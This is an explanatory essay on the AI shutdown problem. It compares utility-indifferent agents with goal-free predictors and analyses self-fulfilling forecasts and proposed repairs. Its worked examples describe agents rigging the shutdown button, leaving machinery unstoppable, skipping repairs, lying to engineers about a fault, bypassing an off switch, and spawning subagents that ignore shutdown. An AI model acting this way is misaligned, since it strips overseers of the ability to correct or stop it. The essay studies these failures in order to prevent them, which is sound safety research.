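| Plan | Value with compensation by action | Value with compensation by full history |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses after 99% of tails | 9.9 | 5 |
| Let programmers press after 80% of heads | 1.7 | 5 |
| Enter the 1 in 1,000 lottery, with an arm that presses after 99.99% of losses | 9.1 | 0.01 |

With compensation by history, the agent has no reason to interfere with programmers who press the button after heads, and it prefers a guaranteed 5 units to the lottery. Outside such simple examples, the problems described earlier remain. Someone has to sort the possible histories, and the agent may still care whether anyone tries to press the button.

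### Why a predictor has no reason to build the arm

Suppose someone asks a predictor how likely the coin is to land heads, given that nobody presses the button. It should answer 50% if the agent only watches and 99% if the agent has built the arm. The indifferent agent builds the arm because it multiplies these same probabilities by the 10 units it gets for heads, but the predictor has no U_N, so it gets nothing for heads. *AI Safety* (2026) makes this point more generally about the Scientist AI, whose predictor can forecast how an action would change the world but doesn't increase its training objective by causing the change.

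The motive returns if people build an agent that uses these probabilities in the wrong way. For example, a program might ask the predictor how well each plan would turn out if nobody pressed the button, then carry out the plan with the best result. That program would build the arm even if all the predictor's answers were correct. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the formal safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

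All this assumes that training has produced a predictor without goals. An inner optimizer hidden in the network could have its own reasons to influence the button.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a predictor without goals affects the world when people read its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* shows that two opposite predictions can both be valid, using the example of a highly trusted system that predicts share prices. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall.

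*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines a self-fulfilling prediction, or fixed point, as one that matches what the forecaster believes given that it has made that prediction. For the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues write the condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here Q is the predictor, y is the event people ask about, and x is the context. The term "do(release q)" means that the surrounding code releases the answer q, so the predictor considers what the answer would cause rather than treating it as evidence about what was already true.

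Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks the system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the system announced them, but other answers would not. For example, announcing 0.4 leads to a 31% chance of success on the curve Heitzig uses for people's reactions.

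The three answers differ in stability. Suppose the system announces 0.4, observes that about 31% of such startups succeed, and announces 0.31 to the next group. If it continues this way, its answers fall to about 0.23, then 0.17, and settle at 0.1. If it starts above 0.8, its answers settle at 0.9. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* finds that several methods of repeated learning lead to fixed points or close to them. The starting point determines the result, so the system can end up at 0.1 without preferring that startups fail.

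A system rewarded for accuracy on real outcomes would have a motive to steer them. Under the squared-error rule, a correct forecast of p has an expected penalty of p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.8 and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. If 0.1 and 0.8 were the only self-fulfilling forecasts and the system had to choose one, it would score better with 0.1, which would make the startup likely to fail.

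The system might do even better with a false answer. On Heitzig's curve, if the system announces that the startup has no chance, the real chance of success falls to 5%. The expected penalty is then 0.05, compared with 0.09 for an honest answer of 10%. Announcing certain success also gives a penalty of 0.05, because the startup then succeeds 95% of the time. The scoring rule rewards honesty when the answer cannot affect the outcome. Here the answer does affect it, so the rule rewards extreme answers that make the outcome easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the most predictable worlds might be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence.

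Training in the Scientist AI design never scores the predictor on the effects of its answers, so the predictor gets no reward for making the startup fail. But someone still has to decide which answer the founder receives.

### Choosing among answers that would all come true

Bengio and colleagues give this decision to the scaffold, the code around the predictor. For each possible answer q, the scaffold can query the predictor for the probability that the startup would succeed if q were released. Each query has a single correct answer, given the prior and the data. The scaffold then searches for values of q that match the predictor's output. If it finds more than one, it must select among them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

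Different criteria for choosing an answer can lead to different choices. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the designers counted the startup's failure as a harm, the scaffold would release 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that commits the least about the future. If this means the answer closest to an even chance, the scaffold would release 0.8. That answer comes true only if people react exactly as expected, since a slightly lower announcement leads towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one towards 0.9.

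Heitzig objects that choosing among the answers is already an act, and proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. People who hear a set may settle on any part of it and act on that part, so Heitzig asks for the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result. The method starts with the probability of success if the system gave no answer, which is 40% in the example. It adds the probability that would follow from announcing this value, then the probabilities that would follow from announcing each part of the enlarged set, and repeats this last step until nothing new appears.

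For the startup, this gives the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered values up to 0.40. The set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because people who start from 0.4 would never reach them. A second rule includes every self-fulfilling answer, which gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. The system has nothing to choose under either rule, but people have to decide which rule to use. The second is more even-handed, though such a wide range gives the founder very little information.

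Sometimes no answer a predictor could give would come true. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public prediction can exist even though people react to it. Their proof relies on reactions that change smoothly with the prediction, but real decisions often have a threshold. Suppose an engineer will reinforce a dam if she hears that its risk of failure is 6% or more. The risk is 1% if she reinforces it and 9% if she doesn't. Any answer of 6% or more is too high because she will reinforce the dam, and any answer below 6% is too low because she won't.

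In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release an answer that comes as close as possible to being correct. If the engineer hears 5%, she leaves the dam as it is and the risk is 9%. If she hears 6%, she reinforces it and the risk is 1%. When answers have to be whole percentages, 5% is the closest, because it is 4 points too low while 6% is 5 points too high. The more accurate answer therefore leaves the higher risk. If she would also do nothing without an answer, the guardrail lets the 5% through, because releasing it adds no harm compared with silence. With the same estimates from the predictor, a scaffold whose written criterion was the lowest probability of harm would release 6% or more.

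A predictor can avoid the choice by estimating what would happen if nobody read its answer, as the counterfactual oracle does. Heitzig objects that people who have read the answer are no longer in the situation it describes. In the founder's case, the answer would be 40%, but her chance of success falls to 31% once she and her investors have read it.

The choice can also arise again when several systems answer the same question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own prediction, but takes into account that people will read the other's. The oracles can agree only on a prediction that comes true once people have read it, so together they search for a fixed point that neither would look for alone.

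### Steering with accurate answers

When any of many answers would come true if released, a predictor could in principle steer events by choosing among them, without ever being wrong. In the random-walk model of Bengio and colleagues, the counter's chance of stepping right equals the predictor's released answer if that answer is between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance is 0.25 for lower answers and 0.75 for higher ones. Every answer from 0.25 to 0.75 is therefore accurate.

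Suppose a predictor has the goal of getting the counter to 5. It answers 0.75 whenever the counter is below 5, 0.25 whenever it is above 5, and 0.5 when it is at 5. The counter moves half a step towards 5 per turn on average. Starting from 0, it first reaches 5 after an average of 10 turns, and in the long run it spends about 78% of its time within one step of 5. The predictor's answers would look perfectly calibrated in any record of its performance.

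Consequence-invariance excludes this predictor. Let b(z) be the amount by which the answer at position z exceeds 0.5, so that a positive b pushes the counter right and a negative b pushes it left. Consider a swap that reverses every random step and replaces each released answer q with 1 − q. It exchanges right and left while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers before and after the swap, so

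Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

It follows that b(−z) = −b(z). Any push at one position requires an equal and opposite push at its mirror image, and there can be no push at 0. The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule because it outputs 0.75 at 0. The same argument rules out steering from every position towards any fixed target other than 0.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives no protection for a target such as 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. This is a serious limit, because a harmful event can have the same symmetry. Suppose harm occurs whenever the counter is five or more steps from 0 in either direction. A predictor could push right from every positive position and left from every negative one, driving the counter towards harm without breaking the mirror rule, which only makes it treat 5 and −5 alike.

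A preference for predictable events would also pass this test. The same predictor answers 0.75 or 0.25 everywhere except at 0, so its expected penalty under the squared-error rule is usually 0.1875 per step, compared with 0.25 for a predictor that always answers 0.5. This preference doesn't favour one side, so the mirror rule cannot exclude it. The ban on rewarding consequences must exclude it instead.

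The result also depends on the prior over the predictor's own answers. The swap preserves prior probabilities only because Bengio and colleagues treat all possible sets of released answers as equally likely. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the predictor giving the answers that steer towards 5, those answers would be the posterior, which is always consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

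Consequence-invariance doesn't constrain predictions about events that the past has already determined. If hidden damage means that the dam will fail this year whatever anyone does, a predictor that put the risk at 1% would be badly wrong but wouldn't violate the condition. The condition can still apply to the answer's effects on how people respond, such as whether they evacuate, because the past hasn't determined that.

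### Influence without a motive

A system manipulates people through its answers if it gives those answers because of their effects. The indifferent agent manipulates its button in this sense, because it builds the arm for the effect the arm will have. A goal-free predictor may ruin the founder's company by telling her that her chance is 0.1, but that effect plays no part in producing the answer.

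*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes a similar distinction for agents. It proposes training them not to intend to affect delicate parts of their environment, such as people's preferences. This differs from training them to avoid any influence on those parts or to keep them constant. An agent trained this way can still have a large effect on those parts, because it has no reason to avoid one.

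A system can do serious harm by influencing events even if it has no motive to influence them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in medicine. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% chance of surviving with or without an operation, so their doctors don't operate. One in ten survives, and the model appears accurate. If four in ten would have survived with the operation, three in every ten patients died because of the prediction, and the hospital's records contain no sign of an error.

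Predictions can also lead people to do things they would never have considered otherwise. *Predicting perverse donors*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI that only predicts can still act indirectly in this way. Whether it would depends on how strongly self-confirming the unusual predictions are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can search widely enough to find them. A system without goals has no motive to search for them, but code that looks for self-consistent answers might still find one.

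A further danger of manipulation is that a system with a motive adapts when people try to stop it. If the programmers dismantle the arm, the indifferent agent can gain by building another or by provoking them into pressing the button themselves. A predictor without goals doesn't adapt this way. If the doctors operate on some of the patients with low scores, the model has no reason to lower the other scores to keep those patients away from surgery. The doctors can discover the mistake by trying the operation.

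A predictor can influence whether it is shut down without having a motive to survive. Suppose the people who run the Scientist AI ask how likely they are to shut it down this year. An answer of 70% would lead them to plan a replacement, and an answer of 10% would lead them to build new services that depend on the system, so either answer would turn out to be right. Nothing in the predictor favors one answer over the other, so the scaffold chooses. If the designers have told the scaffold to prefer the less harmful answer and have listed interruptions of service as a harm, it will release 10% and make a shutdown less likely. The designers can find this preference in the code and remove it, and the predictor has no motive to resist.

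## Whether each system keeps the button working

A shutdown button is useful only if pressing it stops everything that needs to stop. Its wiring can corrode, and an agent may write software or build other agents that don't respond to the button. Some person or system therefore has to keep the button working. Neither an indifferent agent nor a goal-free predictor has a reason of its own to do this.

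### Machinery that cannot stop

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It can design the software to stop the machinery safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but doing so takes some time and computing power.

Suppose the agent expects 100 units of normal utility if it makes the machinery stoppable and 101 if it saves itself the trouble. The shutdown utility U_S strongly favours stoppable machinery. A press is worth 20 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps running. The compensation term makes up the difference between the two branches:

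| | Stoppable machinery | Unstoppable machinery |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 100 | 101 |
| U_S after a press | 20 | −1,000 |
| Compensation term | 100 − 20 = 80 | 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101 |
| Corrected utility after a press | 20 + 80 = 100 | −1,000 + 1,101 = 101 |

The agent therefore makes the machinery unstoppable, for a gain of 1 unit. A harsher U_S would not change this choice. If a press with unstoppable machinery were worth −1,000,000, the compensation would be 1,000,101 and the agent would still gain 1 unit.

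Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper is the general result. Let v_N(a) be the normal utility that the agent expects from first action a if no press follows, and v_S(a) the shutdown utility that it expects if one does. For two first actions a and b, suppose that

ε = v_N(a) − v_N(b) > 0
δ = v_S(b) − v_S(a) > 0

The agent then prefers a to b, however small ε is and however large δ is, because by Theorem 4 it ranks its first actions by v_N alone. In the example, ε is 1 and δ is 1,020.

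An agent without the compensation term would have made the better choice here. If it cannot influence the button and a press has a probability of one half, stoppable machinery is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 to it, and unstoppable machinery is worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −449.5. It would keep the machinery stoppable unless the chance of a press were below about 1 in 1,000. The prospect of a bad shutdown gives this agent reasons both to block the button and to prepare for a press. Compensation removes both reasons because it makes up for whatever the agent would lose in a shutdown, including losses it causes.

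When someone presses the button, the agent switches to maximizing U_S, as Theorem 3 guarantees. Stopping the machinery would now serve U_S, but the agent can no longer do it. The guarantee covers only the choice among the actions still available, and the agent may have given up the ability to stop the machinery before anyone pressed the button.

Soares and colleagues regard this as harder to fix than managing the news, because indifference works by compensating the agent for losses in a shutdown. Armstrong's 2010 formula, at least, doesn't avoid the failure in this example, though they state in passing that his own version of the method does. The formula compares worlds with the same history up to the event. The agent writes the software before the event, so the unstoppable machinery is part of the history in both worlds. A press is then worth −1,000 + 1,000 + 101 = 101, as before. Compensation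 by history removes the gain from the coin and the arm but not this one.

The same reasoning applies to repairs. Suppose a worn contact registers only half of the button presses, and replacing it would take time the agent could use to gain 1 unit of U_N. Repairing the contact is worth 99 to the agent and ignoring it is worth 100, so the agent ignores it. It also won't tell the programmers about the fault if their visit would interrupt its work. It would fix the contact only if the repair helped with its normal task, or by chance if the repair left U_N unchanged.

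### When dismantling the button pays slightly

An indifferent agent may also destroy a working button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small the incentive can be. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. Such a system normally has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is evidence that stopping is better. Carey considers the case where the programmers have made a mistake in the reward function itself.

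In Carey's model, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward function contains a sign error, so it counts the −50 as 54. A faulty AI always takes the risky action, whatever the person recommends, because it expects a reward of at least 2. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the person's average result, which is enough to make the average negative.

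Adding an off switch helps if the programmers hard-code obedience, but not if the AI decides for itself whether to obey, since a faulty AI sees no reason to stop. With obedience hard-coded, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. This strategy earns 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

The problem returns if the AI can bypass the button the person uses to order the shutdown. Carey tries to remove the AI's motive to resist with what the paper calls a very naive form of utility indifference, in which an AI that reaches the button gets as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. Whether the person gains from using the system then depends on a trivial difference in the AI's payoff. If bypassing the button slightly lowers that payoff, the AI goes to the button and lets the person shut it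 down, and the person's average payoff is again 0.9. If bypassing the button slightly raises the AI's payoff, the faulty AI bypasses it, and no strategy gives the person a positive average.

Carey thinks a slight benefit is as realistic as a slight cost, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts or for the computing power that runs it. The model can also describe an AI that removes the actuators it would need to shut down. On that reading, the model shows that the AI fails to preserve its shutdown behaviour in its subagents.

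This version is naive because compensation begins only when the AI reaches the button, so nothing offsets its earlier incentive to go around it. Carey also considers making shutdown worth exactly as much as avoiding it. The AI would then be indifferent between the two, and its choice would often be undefined. The programmers could tell it to let the person break ties, but it would then defer to the person whenever its actions could change the probability of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

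The 2015 formula does cover the earlier choice, but it doesn't protect the button either. If the spare parts raise v_N from 100 to 101, the agent takes them.

### Subagents that don't obey

Carey and Everitt build the problem into their definition of shutdown. Their model has five steps:

1. The AI makes a first decision.
2. A person asks it to shut down or lets it continue.
3. The AI decides whether to obey.
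4. The AI and all its subagents shut down, or at least one of them keeps running.
5. The person benefits or suffers from the result.

The third and fourth steps are separate because an AI may decide to obey a shutdown request and still be unable to shut down. This can happen if its first decision created subagents that ignore the request. The running example is a chatbot whose training rewards long conversations. When asked to stop, it might open a new chat window and continue there.

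Proposition 16 of their paper gives four conditions under which utility indifference works. Every instruction must have a probability above zero, and shutting down must never have a negative expected value for the person. The other two conditions must hold after any first decision that is best for the AI's normal goal, assuming no shutdown request will come. The person must still be vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever carrying on has worse expected results for them than stopping, and the AI must still have some way to obey that also stops its subagents. If all four conditions hold, a large enough penalty for failing to shut down makes the AI obey in every situation its own behaviour leads to.

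Theorem 6 shows that an indifferent agent has no reason to satisfy the condition about subagents. In the machinery example, the agent chooses as if the button will not be pressed, so its best decision is to make the machinery unstoppable. No later action would then count as a full shutdown, so the condition fails and the proposition does not apply. If stoppable machinery had been worth 101 and unstoppable machinery 100, the condition would have held. Whether the button still works therefore depends on which design happens to suit the agent's normal goal. Carey and Everitt also conclude that indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown request and may therefore build subagents that ignore it.

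The condition about vigilance can fail in the same way. In one of their examples, the AI earns a little more by manipulating a person who would prefer a shutdown half the time. The manipulated person no longer knows when to press the button, and sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown. The button still works and the AI obeys every request it receives, but the person's average result is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

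### A predictor's lack of motives

A goal-free predictor wouldn't dismantle its off switch for spare parts, because it has no use for them. But it also has no motive to keep the switch working, because nothing in its training rewards it for repairing the switch, warning anyone about a fault or making sure that other systems have switches.

One reply is that a predictor doesn't need these motives. It returns probabilities and keeps no memory between queries, so its operators can shut it down by no longer running it, which leaves no plan half-finished and no machinery running. It also builds no successors, since developers decide whether and how to train the next version. People can therefore maintain the shutdown button as they would on any other machine.

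The reply is strong for the predictor itself. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to help maintain their own safety measures because a capable system might become very hard to correct without its cooperation, especially after building subsystems or modifying itself. A predictor doesn't build subsystems or modify itself. Carey and Everitt's model also allows for a request that shuts the AI down whatever it decides, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. Operators can shut down a predictor this way as long as they control the computers it runs on.

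A predictor can also help with maintenance if an engineer asks it, for example, how likely it is that every crane will stop within five seconds of a press. If it has good evidence of a worn contact, it should give a low probability. An indifferent agent is less trustworthy here because it chooses its answers, like its other actions, to maximize utility. Suppose it has already written unstoppable software that gives it 101 units of utility, and admitting this would lead the programmers to demand a rewrite that reduces this by 2 units. A truthful answer yields 99 units and a false one 101, so the agent says that the machinery will stop, unless U_N itself penalizes the lie by more than 2 units.

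But the engineer has to ask whether the contact is worn. The guardrail around the Scientist AI wouldn't make the system volunteer a warning, because it only screens answers to questions that someone has asked and holds back the dangerous ones.

Designers could set the guardrail to check for loss of human control as the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe one such event, in which the system meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for example by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. The guardrail would then withhold answers that made this event sufficiently more likely. This would protect the button from the system's own answers, but not from rust or careless operators.

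The people who maintain the switch may also become unwilling to use it. Carey and Everitt require an AI to be "cautious", meaning that people can always shut it down without making themselves worse off on average. Otherwise, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A predictor has no motive to make itself indispensable or to keep people from becoming dependent on it. If a hospital comes to rely on a predictor for every diagnosis, shutting it down may do too much harm for anyone to press the switch, even if the switch works perfectly.

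### Writing the control software

The reply is weaker when people use a predictor to make other things. Suppose the builders ask a system based on a goal-free predictor, instead of the indifferent agent, to write the software that will control the machinery. What determines whether this software obeys a stop command?

The Scientist AI predictor only gives probabilities, so something else has to propose the programs, such as an ordinary coding model. The surrounding code can then ask the predictor about each proposal. Suppose it gives these answers about two programs:

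| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the building on time | 90% | 91% |
| Halts all machinery within five seconds of a stop command | 99% | 2% |

If the surrounding code picks the program most likely to finish on time, it picks B, as the indifferent agent did, even though the predictor has no goals and answered both questions accurately. A wider search makes the problem worse, because code that compares a million programs on speed alone is more likely to find one that saves a few minutes by ignoring interruptions. If the code instead rejects every program with less than a 95% chance of stopping on command, it picks A.

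The builders could also ask which program an experienced engineer would most likely write. If such engineers usually include an emergency stop, the most likely program will include one too. But asking about an engineer in a hurry might produce a program without one.

Whether the guardrail catches program B depends on how the designers have defined harm and on what happens if the system gives no answer. Suppose harm means a serious injury, which has a probability of 0.1% with program A or with no program, and 0.3% with program B. Releasing B raises the log-odds of an injury by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds it. Now suppose that without new software, workers would drive the machinery by hand, with a 0.4% chance of an injury. Program B is safer than that, so the guardrail releases it, even though A would be safer still. Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail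 that judges actions needs a cautious default to compare them with, and driving by hand is not a cautious default here. If the designers had defined harm as a cyberattack, B's injury risk would not trigger the guardrail in either case.

So the builders have to require stoppable software in the request, the selection rule or the definition of harm. The indifferent agent's programmers could similarly add a penalty to U_N. If the penalty for unstoppable machinery is 10 units, its normal utility falls from 101 to 91, and the agent makes the machinery stoppable. But a selection rule, like the penalties that Soares and colleagues reject, covers only what people thought to define.

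The predictor still has an advantage, because the builders can read and correct the selection rule. They can also query the predictor about any program before they use it, and if training goes as intended, it has no motive to distort the answer. The answer may still be wrong. For example, if the data contain nothing about how the cranes behave in a power cut, the predictor may not predict that the stop command fails in one. The builders would have to test the software to find out.

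Once the software is running, switching off the predictor doesn't stop the cranes, just as halting the indifferent agent doesn't stop machinery that doesn't respond to the button. In Carey and Everitt's terms, a system that includes both the predictor and the software has not shut down until the cranes have stopped.

### Not interfering and preserving

An agent doesn't interfere with its button if it won't give anything up to make a press more or less likely. It preserves the button if it will give something up to keep the button working. Under the 2015 formula, the agent won't give anything up for either purpose, so it won't preserve the button if doing so would set back its normal goal at all.

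Preventing manipulation can conflict with keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that spends extra effort ensuring that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands. The programmers see this, trust the agent more and become less likely to press the button. The agent has given up some normal utility and lowered the probability of a press, and their first theorem describes an agent that manipulates its programmers in the same terms. A rule against every such action would forbid careful maintenance as well as manipulation.

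The table below compares the two systems on the 2015 paper's five requirements and on repair, which appears only in the paper's informal account. The comparison assumes that training has produced a predictor without goals.

| Requirement | Indifferent agent (2015 formula) | Goal-free predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down after a press | Yes, as far as it still can | Yes, because its operators stop running it |
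| Has no incentive to prevent a press | Partly; it gains by preventing presses that follow good news | Yes |
| Has no incentive to cause a press | Partly; it gains by causing presses after bad news | Yes |
| Builds only systems that obey the button | No | Builds none; people and code decide what to build from its answers |
| Otherwise maximizes U_N | Yes, as if no press will come | Has no U_N to maximize |
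| Repairs the button or reports a fault | Only if this costs it no normal utility | Cannot repair it; gives the probability of a fault if someone asks |

The predictor does best on the requirements that forbid an incentive, because it has no incentives. But Soares and colleagues worded the first and fourth requirements as incentives that the utility function must provide. A predictor fails a literal reading of the first, because nothing gives it an incentive to shut down. Carey and Everitt's definition avoids this problem because it concerns a system's behavior and the consequences, not its incentives. Under that definition, the test for a predictor is whether everything stops when someone asks.

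A predictor also meets the fourth requirement trivially, because it builds nothing and so never builds anything disobedient. Under the stricter informal account, a corrigible system should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down. A predictor does nothing to preserve that ability, so others have to do it.

For an agent that does build things, someone has to decide how much it should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues warn against telling it to preserve that behaviour no matter what, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. If the programmers instead set a limit of 5 units, the agent would give up 1 unit to make the machinery stoppable, but not 6. Some later designs give an agent a reason to preserve the switch. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), for example, the agent tends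 to protect the reward function that makes its successors shut down.

### Whether preservation belongs in the shutdown problem

Thorstad leaves preservation out of the shutdown problem. In the 2015 paper's informal account, a system should tolerate shutdown, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. Thorstad's paper covers only the first of these. Thornley's version of the problem is also narrow, requiring only a competent agent that obeys its button and doesn't interfere with it.

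Thorstad changes this version in three ways. The conditions apply only in specified circumstances, because people may want different behaviour in different situations. Any request to shut down counts, with or without a button. And the agent is allowed to encourage people to shut it down, since this could be desirable if its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe.

Other researchers keep the preservation requirement. Nayebi requires any subagents or successors to respect shutdown commands. Carey and Everitt include subagents in the meaning of shutdown, so an AI has not obeyed a shutdown command if its subagents keep running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of changing an agent's goal that meets four of the five requirements directly but needs an extension to cover new agents. This suggests that a method can prevent interference without meeting the preservation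 requirement.

Thorstad's choice limits the scope of one paper and doesn't imply that preservation is unimportant. A narrow problem also makes it easier to see which safety measures are worth the loss in performance. Each added requirement can reduce performance, and Thorstad calls this reduction a safety tax. In the machinery example the tax is only 1 unit, but it might be much larger for an agent that had to check every program it wrote.

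Repair is the easier part to leave out, because people can inspect and mend the button themselves. A broken button also matters less if any shutdown request counts, since people can type a message or speak to the agent instead.

Preservation is harder to exclude because Thorstad's paper examines the claim that people could stop a dangerous AI by shutting it down before it caused a catastrophe. Suppose the construction agent receives an urgent request and halts its own program at once, while its machinery carries on towards a gas main. If "shut down" refers only to the original program, the agent has met the condition, but the disaster still happens. If it refers to whatever is causing the danger, the agent must have kept the machinery stoppable, so preservation is part of the problem again.

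The same ambiguity affects the predictor. On the narrow reading, it shuts down when its operators stop running it, whether or not the cranes stop too. On the wider reading, the builders need a stop command that reaches the cranes, and the predictor will not add one unless the request or the surrounding code calls for it.

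## Whether indifference can be repaired while the agent keeps its goals

An agent with goals can do work that a predictor leaves to people and other programs, so designers have good reason to try repairing utility indifference before giving up goals. The 2015 formula needs two repairs: one to stop the agent from arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck, and one to make it keep the button working even when this takes some effort.

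### Treating the press as an outside intervention

The indifferent agent builds the arm because, once the arm is built, an unpressed button means that the coin probably landed heads. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's proposal, described in Arbital's article on utility indifference, blocks this inference. Their agent imagines that someone outside sets the button's position, regardless of what would normally have moved it. The notation for this is do(press) or do(no press).

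Holding the button does not affect the coin, which lands heads half the time either way. So under do(no press), building the arm is worth no more than watching, and the agent has no reason to build it.

The proposal also replaces the compensation term with weights. The agent looks for an action that gives the highest value of

(1 − q) × E[U_N | a; do(no press)] + q × E[U_S | a; do(press)]

where q is the real probability of a press if it takes that action. While it compares actions, it treats q as fixed, so it gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. A bad shutdown still counts against a plan, because nothing compensates for it. In the construction example, with q at one half, the agent therefore makes the machinery stoppable, as the agent without compensation did. In these two examples, the rule repairs both failures.

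However, there may be no action that fits its own q. The article shows this for a simpler version of the rule without the do operator. In the asteroid example, where a hit is 99% likely, the agent first assumes a 10% chance of a press. It plans to press the button if the asteroid hits, which seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 10%. But this plan makes the real chance of a press 99%. With q at 99%, the agent does better to press if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance of a press 1%. With q at 1%, it goes back to pressing after a hit, and the cycle repeats.

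The causal version removes the apparent benefit of such plans, but the article reports a suspicion that it makes the agent assign a very low probability to the actual world. Suppose the programmers press the button exactly when they see smoke, which happens 1% of the time. The agent gives the press branch a weight of 1%. Within that branch it still gives smoke a 1% chance, because it treats the press as an outside intervention, which is not evidence of smoke. A press with smoke therefore gets a weight of 0.01%, a hundredth of its true probability, and the agent prepares mainly for presses that happen for no reason. If the programmers press only when several rare events coincide, the weight on the real situation can be close to zero. The article leaves open how such an agent would behave.

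### Compensating at the moment of the press

Another repair keeps the compensation but bases it on the agent's situation when someone presses the button. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 unit for every minute by which it beats a deadline. It is 15 minutes from the harbour, its destination, when someone presses a button that redirects it to the station, 40 minutes away. The robot receives 25 units to make up for the longer trip. If a traffic jam had left it 35 minutes from the harbour and 40 from the station, it would receive only 5. The robot therefore loses 20 units to the jam whether or not anyone presses the button, and it can't recover them by arranging a press.

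The robot still won't prepare for a button press. Even if a press is very likely, it won't take a route to the harbour that passes close to the station if that route is a minute longer. This change stops the agent from managing the news but doesn't make it preserve its shutdown behaviour.

Koen Holtman uses compensation of this kind in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. If someone presses the button when the world is in state x, the agent receives

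f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is the utility an agent with only the normal goal would expect from that state onwards, and V_S(x) is the same for an agent with only the shutdown goal. Once the coin has landed tails, V_N(x) is 0, so a press leaves the agent with 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm. Neither term is conditional on the button staying unpressed, so the formula also avoids dividing by zero when a press is certain.

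Holtman tested the formula in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars worth 2 units of reward each or ten electric cars worth 1 each. At the end of the sixth step, the public presses a button that makes each new petrol car worth −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Lobbying reduces its reward by 2 units, but each step of delay is worth 10, so an agent without the compensation term lobbies for delay. If each effort delays the press by two steps, the agent lobbies in every other step and the public never presses the button. With the compensation term, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five lobbying strengths shown, from 0.2 to 5 steps per effort. It built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones.

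The agent was still indifferent only to whether the button was pressed. When pressing or disabling the button also raised car production in that step by 1%, the agent did one or the other. When this lowered production by 1%, it did neither. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to disable. For example, the agent's core could treat the button as pressed whenever it stops receiving fresh, cryptographically signed messages from a control centre. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

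Compensation also made the agent invest badly. In the sixth step, it stopped production to install a line that would build 20 petrol cars per step, although it could predict that the button would be pressed before it ever used the line.

### Giving the agent a reason to preserve shutdown

Holtman adds a penalty to the normal goal to repair the second failure. The agent loses 10,000 units of utility in any state x where V_S(x), the value of shutting down from x, is below a threshold. In the construction example, unstoppable machinery has a shutdown value of −1,000. With a threshold of 0, a single penalty reduces the machinery's normal utility from 101 to −9,899, so the agent makes the machinery stoppable.

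The simulation gave a similar result. A physical process was going to disable electric car production in the tenth step, and the agent could prevent this by building one car fewer in the third step. With compensation alone, the agent didn't prevent it and produced nothing from the tenth step on. When the penalty was added, the agent gave up the one car to keep production going. The same penalty is included in V_N(x), so it doesn't depend on when the button is pressed and gives the agent no reason to lobby.

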